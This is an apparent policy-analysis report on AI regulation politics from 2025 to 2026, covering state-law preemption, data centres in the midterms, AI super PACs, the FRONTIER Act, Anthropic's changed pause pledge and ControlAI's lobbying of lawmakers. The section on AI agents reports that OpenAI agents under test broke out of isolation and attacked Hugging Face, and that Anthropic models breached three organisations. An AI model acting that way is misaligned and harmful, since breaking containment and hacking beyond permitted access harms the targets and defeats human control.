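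Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the preemption effort on 29 November. After a year, the main attempts were the order, a legislative framework and the FTC's proposal, none of which is a statute. It was still unclear whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress acted. Informal pressure may have had more effect. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the White House calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. If a sponsor drops a bill after such a call, there is no court record, so counting lawsuits understates the effect of the order and the campaign around it.

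Opposition to preemption also came from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, disputed that a president could preempt state laws by executive order. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 for federal safety testing and a guarantee that states could keep their own rules.

### How much does each cause explain?

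The election mattered more for some parts of the reversal than for others. The table gives a rough chance that each part would have happened by the end of 2025 if Harris had been president with the same Congress. These numbers are judgements based on the evidence above, and someone else could reasonably put most of them ten or fifteen points higher or lower.

| Part of the reversal | Chance under Harris | Main cause |
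|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers no longer have to report to the federal government | 10% | Presidential election |
| The White House campaigns against state AI laws | 5% | Presidential election |
| Congress passes no broad AI law | 95% | Disagreement in Congress, with no finished bill |
| Federal policy stresses investment and competition with China | 85% | Rivalry with China and industry pressure |
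| The Paris summit centres on economic opportunity | 90% | French industrial policy |
| The EU withdraws its liability directive and seeks to ease the AI Act | 60% | European politics and industry pressure, with some US pressure |
| The G7 leaders' statement omits safety | 30% | Presidential election |

Three of the seven parts depend mainly on who became president, including the only binding federal duty on frontier developers. The election therefore explains nearly all of the reversal for an advocate who cared most about that duty, but it changed very little for one who wanted a broad statute, since no such statute was going to pass anyway.

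The EU figure is the least certain because most of the EU's moves came after Trump took office and European officials had reasons to deny acting under pressure. If internal Commission documents from before November 2024 show that officials already planned to withdraw the directive, the figure should rise to 80% or more.

A later president could restore the reporting duty and end the campaign against state laws almost as quickly as Trump changed these policies. The other changes had causes that a new president would not remove, such as competition with China and several governments' wish for their own AI companies.

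## Is the AI politics of 2026 a return of 2023?

The AI politics of 2026 is only partly a return of 2023. The frontier AI bills before Congress build fairly directly on the work of 2023, but most of the issues that moved voters were new, above all data centres and their effect on electricity bills.

### AI agents break into real companies

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

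Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, according to Axios. The FTC was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents. Later in September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.

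The White House preferred voluntary measures. In early June, before the attack, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

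Only two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed AI guardrails, saying the country needed only a strong and smart president. The incidents probably pushed him towards the accord, though by then companies were also asking for some kind of slowdown. He moved towards promises much like those the British government obtained at Bletchley.

The July attack is the closest thing so far to a focusing event for frontier AI. It was sudden and harmful, but most voters never saw any damage, which on Birkland's account makes strong rules less likely. The new wave of public concern also began before the attack. Fortune (2025) reported signs of an AI backlash in the November 2025 state and local elections, when anger about data centres and power bills helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey.

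### Data centres and the midterms

Data centres are the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (August 2026) described how scattered local disputes about them were growing into a national movement that crossed party lines. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown spent millions on advertisements that called Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and Husted lost. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development. During the campaign he promised to stop issuing permits for new sites, but he also lost.

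Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against data centres, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

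NBC's exit poll is the main evidence that AI mattered to voters. In it, 56% called AI a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Sources differ on what "the issue" was. Lau and colleagues and Crowell & Moring describe it as AI and data centres. But Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same percentages for data centres alone, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. If voters were rating data centres, the 56% mainly measures how they felt about construction projects, and someone who worried about rogue AI but lived far from any site might have answered "minor". The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of concern about AI in general, still less about catastrophic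 risk.

### Why do other polls barely mention AI?

Polls that make voters choose one issue produce very different results. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). A year earlier, when an NBC poll asked voters for the most important issue affecting their 2026 vote, 26% chose constitutional rights, 23% democracy, 16% the cost of living and 10% health care premiums, leaving at most a quarter for everything else (*Midterm Vote Motivations*, 2025). Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the top issues in October.

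Voters in the exit poll could give the highest rating to as many issues as they liked. Among people who voted for Democratic House candidates, 62% called government corruption crucial to their vote, 59% the cost of living and 28% immigration enforcement, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. Fewer than 30% of the same voters called AI data centres crucial. Someone who cares most about prices, then corruption, then a nearby data centre counts towards the 56%, but a poll limited to one top issue would record only their concern about prices.

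Ranking questions can also miss concern about AI when they don't list it as an option. The one Scripps News reports offered only the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration, so voters who cared most about AI had to pick something else. Rating questions can have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) tracks how many Americans see each of 13 national problems as very big, with readings from 2023 to 2026 for most of them, but AI is not on the list.

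These polls therefore can't show whether AI rose or fell among voters' priorities after 2023. The exit poll can't either, because there was no national election in 2023 to compare it with. Testing this would require the same ranking question, with AI on the list, every year since 2023. Pollsters tend to list the issues they expect many people to choose, so AI's absence from the list is weak evidence that few people would have put it first.

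Some of the concern about AI may also be recorded under other issues. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill can reasonably answer "the economy". Concern about AI may also show up as fear for jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. Pew found that 24% of adults called unemployment a very big problem in June 2023, 25% in February 2025 and 36% in April 2026, although AI is only one possible reason for the rise.

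### Did data centres change votes?

The best evidence that data centres mattered to voters would be votes that changed because of them. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, 48% of those who opposed a data centre in their community intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents still leaned Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

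That does not establish that the data centre issue won votes. Trump was promoting data centres while Democrats campaigned against them, so people who were turning against Trump for other reasons may have adopted the Democratic position on them too. In the AP poll, about 40% of voters wanted their vote to express opposition to him. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican, so the issue evidently mattered less to them than party loyalty.

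Data centres probably helped Democrats a little nearly everywhere and perhaps decided a close race or two. Politicians seem to believe the effect was larger, and their belief matters for what Congress does next. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money.

It is unclear how much of this opposition is about AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger disputes, such as those over inequality and the power of technology companies. The reasons respondents gave for their opposition provide limited support for this: 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. But CBS News found that people who expect AI to do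 more harm than good are also the ones who oppose data centres, so the two attitudes are at least connected. Many people probably dislike both and find the local complaint easier to put into words.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

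NDTV Profit reports that Public First, which wants more AI regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future, which wants less regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the report was published, and its candidate has since lost one of them, the Senate race in Mississippi.

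The comparison is very weak evidence about influence, mainly because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. If each of its 48 candidates had an 85% chance of winning without help, about 41 would have won even if the spending had no effect. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one such race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

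The national swing to the Democrats distorts win rates as well. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, so a group's record depends partly on how many Republicans it supported. And a winner may not do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants "federal guardrails".

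Spending can also work by frightening people who are not on the ballot. Leading the Future aimed to do this when it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. His defeat was a win for the anti-regulation side, but the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The side that spent more lost, which makes it hard to argue that money decided the race.

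The more important question is whether the defeat scared other legislators, and nobody has good evidence on that yet. One could check whether state legislators with ambitions for Congress became less willing to sponsor AI bills after June, compared with colleagues who had no such plans. The attack also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the group's only named Democratic donor left in October.

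Scott Wiener is a counterexample to Bores. He had written several of California's AI laws, and he won a House seat there with Public First's support. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI law, won a seat in his state with the same group's help. Their victories show that a record of regulating AI need not end a political career, but not that the record or Public First's money got them elected. They are only two of 435 House members, but they know how to draft AI laws and where such laws face opposition.

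Public First also needs majorities in both chambers to pass a particular bill, while Leading the Future needs only enough allies to delay or weaken it. An 85% win rate could achieve nothing or be more than enough, depending on a few senators who may not have received money from either network.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the House bill most likely to test this. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, after releasing a broader draft in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would have to

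- assess the safety of their models on a continuing basis,
- hire independent auditors,
- report AI incidents to the government.

The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a model, including its use inside the company, after finding that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Executive Order 14110 gave no such power. But unlike Altman's 2023 licensing idea, the bill lets companies proceed unless the government steps in.

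The dispute is mostly about preemption. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would make federal rules a ceiling in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make them a floor instead, so any more protective state law would survive. For example, if the federal act gave companies a week to report a serious incident, New York could keep its 72-hour limit under the revised bill but not under the original.

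Safety groups had fought the preemption clause since the June draft. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called it a "generational mistake". A floor would resolve their objection, but it would also remove the main thing the bill offered industry, which wants one national rulebook. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

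House Democrats can pass such a bill without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if all 56 Democrats voted in favor, they would need at least four Republicans. The president, whose administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws, could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so the 56 Democratic senators would need 11 Republicans to join them, and the 259 Democratic representatives would need 31.

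A federal floor probably has about a 15% chance of becoming law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A federal frontier law that again limits the states might have twice that chance, because the limits would give Republicans a reason to vote for it. Both numbers are guesses, and another serious incident would raise them. Disputes among Democrats could lower them. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

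The Senate has been quicker to act on data centres. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from costs that data centres cause. The bill would also change federal permitting, so some of the 73 senators may have cared more about that.

### How much carried over from 2023?

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and experts' open letters | Data-centre construction, power bills, fear for jobs and break-ins by AI agents |
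| Subjects | Frontier AI, alongside rights, workers and competition | Data centres in the campaign; frontier safety, hacking and jobs in Congress |
| Coalition | Scientists, company leaders and senators from both parties | Local opponents of data centres, environmental groups, safety groups, most Democrats and some Republicans |
| People and institutions | Schumer's forums and the new AI Safety Institute | Schumer still leads Senate Democrats and the institute survives under another name; authors of state AI laws have entered Congress |

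The open letters and the Bletchley summit of 2023 contributed little to the 2026 fight over data centres. If governments and advocates had ignored AI in 2023 while companies developed it just as fast, that fight would probably have looked much the same. Companies would still have built the data centres, residents would have objected to the noise and their utility bills, and Democrats would have noticed those objections.

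Opposition to data centres also bears on whether technology or advocacy drives attention to AI. It grew out of the industry's expansion, and environmental groups and local residents did much of the campaigning. Attention to AI can therefore rise again without a new warning from famous scientists, but it may then focus on a subject those scientists did not choose.

The FRONTIER Act, on the other hand, very likely depended on the earlier work. Its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is the one in Executive Order 14110. The June draft defined catastrophic risk by more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, close to California's definition, and applied its main duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as New York does. Drafters starting afresh would be unlikely to choose all of these numbers, so the overlap is good evidence of copying. The revoked order and the state laws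 gave Congress a starting text, which Schumer lacked in 2023.

Even the call for a pause, the most radical demand of 2023, has come back. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. It resembles the pause letter combined with Altman's proposal for an agency. The bill has almost no chance of passing, but the pause, which in 2023 was a request from outside government, now has sponsors in both chambers.

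The coalition has changed more than the proposals. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that AI needed rules. Three years later, leaders of the two companies were funding opposite sides of an election. Republican politicians are split between Trump and voters who dislike data centres. A new House caucus on AI safety has leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members. Democrats gained from the issue in November, but about half of the people who voted for them in House races thought neither party could handle AI better than the other.

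The frontier bills now depend on the opposition to data centres more than that opposition depends on them. Safety advocates benefit from voters' anger because it makes members of Congress want to do something about AI. Voters angry about electricity bills gain nothing obvious from an audit of a frontier model. If Congress shields households from the cost of data centres, many of these voters may lose interest before the FRONTIER Act reaches the Senate.

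## Did advocates misjudge what was achievable?

Advocates who relied on AI companies' voluntary commitments in 2024 were too optimistic, while others underestimated legislators' willingness to discuss extinction. Some legislators now support a pause or ban, although no government has yet imposed one.

### Why a single tractability figure misleads

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, usually compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. They often define the three so that multiplying them gives the value of an extra dollar:

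(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Tractability, the middle term, measures how much more of a problem people would solve if they put, say, 10% more resources into it.

This works well when progress is steady, but the chance of passing a major law is concentrated in a few years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one year in ten has an open policy window, and that doubling the effort behind a frontier AI law adds 10 percentage points to its chance of passing in such a year and half a point in any other. The average gain is about 1.5 points per year. Someone who measured tractability in 2023 and assumed the result was typical would get about seven times the average, while someone who did so in 2025 would get about a third of it.

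Half a point is also too low for work in quiet years. According to Kingdon, specialists have to finish a proposal before the policy window opens, so some of the 10 points should be credited to the people who drafted it earlier. A funder who considers only whether a law can pass this year will overlook the value of that drafting.

### The plan of 2024

Many AI safety researchers in 2024 shared a rough plan that relied little on legislation:

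1. Companies would buy time by promising in advance to stop or slow down if tests showed that their models had become dangerous.
2. Researchers would use that time to get safety research out of AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful to control.
3. People would turn the results into technical and policy solutions.

Not everyone agreed with this, and some saw it as one Berkeley circle's plan. Its supporters assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for conditional promises. They also assumed that fairly weak systems could do much of the research, and that people could specify the open problems clearly enough to hand them to those systems.

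*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the plan in April. Its author helped write an early proposal for conditional commitments but now thinks they are unlikely to hold when companies make them unilaterally. Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, many companies' policies do not mention withdrawing a model, and xAI may already have broken its own policy.

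The author lists other setbacks too. AI was progressing so fast that almost complete automation of coding by 2028 could not be ruled out, which left less time than the plan needed. Ambitious research programmes, such as those trying to understand models' internal workings, had mostly not succeeded. Anthropic employed so much of the field's talent that the author thought the safety community barely existed outside it, though commenters disputed this, especially for policy work. The new US administration was also openly hostile. This was hardly a misjudgement, since either side had nearly even odds of winning the 2024 election, but a good plan would have allowed for both results.

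The author still answers the title's question with a no. In the third part of *Have we already lost?* (2026), the reasons for hope include these:

- Dangers that were abstract in 2024 had become concrete, and people reason better about concrete ones.
- Government safety institutes and most companies' safety teams had survived.
- The American public distrusted AI, although mostly because of jobs and power use.
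- Anthropic was now competitive with OpenAI, so plans that needed a cautious company in the lead looked more plausible.
- Improvised methods of controlling AI systems had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected.

The midterms confirmed the point about jobs and power use. The point about control looks weaker since the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's success is also an uncertain reason for hope, because the plan depended on the leading company being willing to stop.

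### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before its safeguards were ready.

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

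That exception removes most of the pledge's value. A promise to stop matters most in a close race, when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. A company with a large lead loses little by stopping, so it hardly needs to bind itself in advance.

Anthropic could reply that stopping alone does little good if a less careful company then takes the lead. This is reasonable, but it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors. The original pledge made sense mainly if other companies copied it or governments turned it into law. Other companies adopted weaker versions, and the laws in California and New York do not require a pause.

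By November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asking for legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that his proposed principles included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. A law that bound every company would mean that none had to stop alone. But it would depend on legislators, and the 2024 plan had mostly tried to do without them.

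### Two deadlines

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026. It asked for fairly modest rules, such as requiring developers to publish safety policies like Anthropic's own. California and New York enacted roughly that requirement in time, but Congress passed nothing. The deadline looks quite good as a guess about when serious trouble would start, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three months after it passed.

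Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, set a harder test in late 2024, when he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. He later conceded in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the country was well behind. He thought industry lobbying had weakened the California and New York laws so much that a company could comply by publishing a worthless policy, and no outsider had to check whether the company followed it. Many other state laws dealt with less urgent risks, and American pressure could weaken enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

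Anthropic and Brundage each set a deadline to state what was needed, not to forecast what Congress would do. Someone can believe that a law is urgent while thinking it unlikely to pass, so the missed dates do not show that either was too optimistic about Congress. They would show that only if Anthropic or Brundage had made plans that depended on a law passing in time.

Brundage also argues that delay held back the auditing profession, which could have grown in time to cover more AI companies if governments had created demand for audits in 2025. There were too few qualified auditors to check hundreds of companies, so he wanted to concentrate on the top few dozen or fewer. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, so the same shortage could limit what it achieves even if Congress passes it.

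Brundage now hopes to prevent 80% of the harm with 20% of the effort that a slower technology would have allowed. Early in 2026 he called for a federal compromise before the November elections, but that did not happen either. Many policy specialists had told themselves that Congress does nothing in an election year, and he worried that this belief would be self-fulfilling, because a law will not pass if enough people assume it can't and stop working on it.

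### Did safety advocates lack political leverage?

Leicht argued in 2025 that the methods behind the successes of 2023 no longer worked. Advocates had reached politicians such as Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, when few people could explain AI to them. Politicians who knew they didn't understand AI welcomed expert briefings, where the experts could add their own warnings and proposals. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, so they no longer saw the experts as neutral.

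Advocates therefore needed political leverage, and Leicht thought they lacked all three of the usual kinds. People told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not rank the issue highly. Neither party had made AI safety part of its platform. A quiet deal between the parties works only for policies that carry little political risk, and safety rules carried a lot.

He was mostly right about 2025, but advocates did better in 2026 than he expected. He had little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026. They campaigned mainly on data centres, as he might have predicted, but House Democrats took up frontier legislation after they won. His point about cheap policies has held up better, as the dispute over preemption in the FRONTIER Act shows.

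Leicht's advice fared worse than his diagnosis. He warned advocates against "poisoned wins", including broad state AI laws and alliances with environmentalists against data centres. Yet both state laws and anger about data centres have since helped advance frontier AI legislation in Congress. Leicht feared that such wins would make new enemies for the safety movement, and if they did, his advice may still have been sound.

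### How soon did a pause become discussable?

Holly Elmore organises PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause AI development. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that safety experts in Berkeley told her around 2023 that a pause was nearly impossible. They said that voters did not care enough about AI and that extinction was too strange a subject for politicians or a mass movement. Elmore thinks people forget how far the Overton window (the range of ideas treated as acceptable in public debate) has moved, because they assume they always held their present views.

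Elmore's examples from June 2026 vary in strength. Mitt Romney, a former Republican presidential candidate, had just called AI extinction risk the country's most urgent priority, which is good evidence that the subject had become respectable. Elmore also says that Americans rank AI danger above abortion and guns, but she names no poll, and an issue could rank above both and still decide few votes.

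That month, the White House temporarily restricted a new Anthropic model, a step she calls a partial pause. Anthropic could still develop its next model, but the restriction showed that even an administration opposed to AI regulation would intervene quickly against a particular system.

The experts were therefore wrong about how soon politicians would discuss a pause, but not, so far, about whether one would happen. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) reports that the Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee. They would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and set prison terms of up to 20 years.

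It is also unclear how much of the change was due to campaigners. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the American and British bills to fears about powerful systems escaping human control, and those fears had grown after a summer of break-ins by AI agents.

### What is a parliamentarian's signature worth?

The campaign group ControlAI has tested the pessimists' belief about politicians more directly. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed British lawmakers one at a time on extinction risk and asked them to sign a public statement. In August 2026 its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, listed more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. The group also reported there that it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

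*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Both writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest. They count 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Roughly three full-time advisers gathered the signatures in sixteen months, or about 30 signatures per adviser per year.

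This is strong evidence against the claim that politicians would find the subject too strange, even though those who agreed to meet were probably more open to it than the rest. The break-ins of July 2026 also can't explain signatures that ControlAI had collected by May.

The published total has grown little since then. ControlAI had over 100 supporters in February and 125 in early May. Fortune (2026) in late July and the group's own site in August both gave the figure as "more than 125" or something similar. Recruitment may have slowed, or ControlAI may not have updated a round number.

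lgonza also put the share of parliamentarians who had signed at about 8.9%. That implies a total of some 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, so the calculation seems to include the 32 devolved signatories but not the legislatures they sit in. Counting Westminster alone gives about 6.6%.

The signatories agreed to a fairly mild statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that experts take extinction risk seriously and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but its only demand is that Britain deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep the party's promise. The statement does not mention a ban. Leaving it out was part of ControlAI's method, since the group's *What We Learned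 from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) describes moving lawmakers from awareness of the problem towards the case for prohibition.

Fewer lawmakers have taken the more demanding steps.

| Step | British lawmakers | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the statement | 125 by May 2026, including 93 at Westminster | Labour's promised law has not appeared |
| Sign a letter asking the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence | More than 70 MPs and peers, September 2026 | The government declined |
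| Co-sponsor an amendment on powers to shut down AI systems in an emergency | 11 MPs, March 2026 | The government rejected the idea |

The letter is the best sign that signatures can lead to further action. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, mentions Alex Sobel's supporters in general and names five signatories, including Robin Butler, the former head of the civil service. Four of the five had already signed the milder statement. Some signatories have also acted individually. Hunt (2026) argued publicly for a pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency shutdown powers in the House of Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reports that another signatory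 secured the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber, on 19 November.

The bill behind the letter came from Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, and ControlAI drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or neutralise human authorities. Because it is hard to establish what a system could do before someone has built it, the bill would also let the government restrict "precursors". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one has no government support.

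lgonza's comparison with eight other British campaigns shows how little signatures can predict. ControlAI recruited faster than nearly all of them. But the only one that the comparison credits with legislation is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008. It had 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI has nothing on that scale, although its British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails.

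Ministers also hear far more from industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time.

British politics did move late in 2026. A Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill that would let a new regulator pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put human control of AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which is close to what the September letter asked for.

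However, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The government created that institute in 2023, so his shift may owe more to the Bletchley period than to the later signatures. He was also responding to a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. He said AI tools had enabled the attack, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

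ControlAI (2026) aimed to turn momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change" in 2026. By late that year, it had influenced debates and bills but had not obtained a law. A lawmaker's signature is easy to obtain, but it is probably worth a little more than its wording suggests because some signatories go on to do more. ControlAI could measure its effect by inviting lawmakers to briefings in random order, then comparing the speeches and votes of those it had briefed with those of lawmakers still waiting.

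### Who was wrong about what?

| Subject | Misjudgement | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | That a company would keep a costly promise when its competitors had not made the same one | Supporters of the 2024 plan, and Anthropic when it made the pledge |
| Legislators | That they would avoid extinction risk as too strange | The Berkeley experts, as Elmore remembers them |
| Legislators | That support from backbenchers would bring policy change within a year | ControlAI, on the evidence so far |
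| Public opinion | That AI would not become an issue that could win votes in 2026 | Leicht in part, since the issue was data centres |
| Public opinion | That concern about AI is close to support for a pause | Elmore, at least in her choice of evidence |
| Time | That AI progress would leave longer to prepare | Supporters of the 2024 plan |

Brundage is missing from the table because he was right that time was short and did not claim that Congress would act.

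Supporters of the 2024 plan relied on companies' promises largely because they thought governments would not stop AI development, so underestimating legislators led them to expect too much of companies. Three people briefing lawmakers for a year could have tested those doubts about governments in 2023 at little expense. Lawmakers might have been less receptive then, since those who signed in 2025 and 2026 had seen two more years of AI progress.

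## Did asking for too much provoke the backlash?

Asking for too much probably strengthened the opposition to AI regulation, but most of that opposition would have formed anyway. Companies and trade groups fought narrow bills as well as broad ones when the bills threatened their business. In California and Colorado, ambitious first attempts also led to weaker laws that passed easily.

A backlash is organised opposition that would not have formed, or would have been weaker, without the demand that provoked it. It can result from overreach, which means asking for more than one has the political support to win and losing future influence as a result. Opponents of AI rules did organise after advocates asked for them, but this was a backlash only if a smaller request would have met less resistance.

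### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht made the case against the early campaigns in Tech Policy Press in December 2024, two months after California's governor vetoed a major safety bill. His argument has four premises:

1. *Lost credibility.* Advocates wanted rules for capabilities that did not exist yet, so they had to describe dangers vividly. Their careful qualifications got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came to see AI-designed pathogens as an urgent threat, and when later tests suggested that current models added little danger, they trusted the advocates less.
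2. *Costs before benefits.* Companies face paperwork and limits as soon as a rule takes effect, but a rule against a future disaster makes nobody's life noticeably better in the meantime.
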